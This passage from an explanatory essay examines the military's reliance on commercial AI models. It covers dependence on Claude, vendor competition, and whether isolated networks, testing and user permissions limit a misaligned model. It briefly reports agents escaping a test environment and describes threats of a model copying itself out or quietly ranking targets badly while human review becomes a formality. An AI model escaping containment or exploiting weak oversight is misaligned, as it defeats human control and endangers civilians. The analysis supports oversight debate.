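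Having several suppliers has a safety advantage, however, because the armed forces depend less on any one model. In March they relied so heavily on Claude that, according to one of the Post's sources, the government would have used its legal powers to keep the model if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. Commanders who cannot fight without a system will be reluctant to switch it off, even if they suspect a fault. The six months allowed for replacing Claude ended in late August, but on 10 September Michael said that only about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. In an emergency the armed forces could presumably have cut Claude off at once, with some harm to their operations.

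Military competition could also speed up the development of advanced AI in general. The four contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $800 million in total, a small sum for the companies that train the largest models, so political pressure probably matters more than the money. A government that believes the best AI will win wars has a reason to oppose any slowdown that its rivals might not follow. Michael has described freely available American models as a priority because China is developing its own so quickly. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor how people use it.

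Competition between companies adds to the pressure. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and within months it had signed up seven of them, so one developer's refusal did not keep general-purpose models out of the war. But refusing may hurt a company less than the Pentagon hoped. The appeal judges cited evidence that Anthropic had gained customers from the dispute, and OpenAI promised limits similar to Anthropic's when it took over the work.

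### Classified networks, tests and limited permissions

Armed forces can reply that they do not give AI unrestricted access to the internet. They keep classified networks separate from public ones, test software before installing it, and restrict what each user and program may do.

Separate networks protect against an agent that tries to copy itself to a rented computer or attack a company abroad. They are probably much better isolated than the test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped. But they mainly protect the outside world, and in military use the valuable systems are inside the network. A model in Maven could get people killed by ranking targets badly, without escaping. Isolation can also keep out the people who know the model best, as it did when it prevented Anthropic from seeing Claude Gov's risk scores.

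Testing is the most important of the three protections and the hardest to judge from outside. Unlike civilian researchers, the Pentagon can run exercises with real procedures and secret data. But a model's behaviour can depend heavily on details of the task, as the simulated nuclear crises showed, so a good result in one exercise may not carry over to the next. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results after an operation. He told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian deaths, and so don't get them.

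Permissions limit the damage a misaligned model could do, and on the unclassified platform they were still tight in September. One official complained to Vincent that he could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to his inbox, and said that work he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home would take him four hours on government systems. Such limits may not last, because they slow down staff who are being encouraged to use AI. In July the platform's own task force had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents, and another official had told his staff not to bring him any work they hadn't put through AI at least once.

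The most important permission in targeting is the permission to attack, which Cooper said would always stay with humans. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* warns that officers may come to rely too much on the system even though they are supposed to review every target. The forces attacked 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers shared that work, and planners had probably studied some of the targets long before the war, so each review may have taken far longer. The Pentagon has not published figures that would show how long the reviews took, so nobody outside can tell whether human approval in Iran worked as a check or had become a formality.
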